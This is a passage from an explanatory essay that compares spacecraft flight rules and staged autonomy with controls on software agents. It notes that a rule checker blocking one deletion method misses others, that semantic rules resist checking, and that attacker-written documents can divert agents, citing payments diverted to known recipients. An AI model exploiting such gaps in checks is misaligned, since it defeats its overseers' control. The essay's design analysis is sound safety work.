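Space missions also extended the software's authority in stages. EO-1's team ran CASPER's plans from the ground before letting it plan on board, and Perseverance's team first let its planner shift activities and later let it reorder them. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar path for robots, from simulation to ground tests to space. Operators would approve tasks, and a local supervisor could reject actions. A company could start a software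 agent with read-only tools, then let it propose changes for approval, and later let it make small, reversible changes alone.

The strongest objection to the precedent is that a spacecraft has a fixed list of commands and an agent with a command line does not. The agent can delete a file with the standard command, with a short program of its own, or by overwriting the contents. A rule that checks for only one of these methods misses the others. Engineers can list the lunar rover's two irreversible operations, but nobody can list every irreversible action a general computer program might take.

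Spacecraft engineers also have the advantage of working with physical conditions. They can calculate how much power an activity draws or measure whether a cover is open. Many rules for software agents concern meaning, such as whether a message reveals something confidential or whether a customer has really agreed to a change. A program can verify that the customer typed "yes", but not that the customer understood the question. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from their checker.

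Spacecraft also have few goals, and their operators choose most of them in advance. Software agents take requests from many people and read documents that may come from an attacker. Unlike hardware that wears out, an attacker looks for gaps in the rules, and the diverted payments to known recipients show that an instruction can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose.

Spacecraft flight rules are a good precedent for an agent with a short list of well-defined tools and rules about amounts, identities or the order of actions, but a weak one for an agent that can write and run any program. Developers can recover some of the spacecraft's advantages by replacing the command line with specific tools and blocking everything else by default, but the agent then loses much of the flexibility they wanted from a language model.
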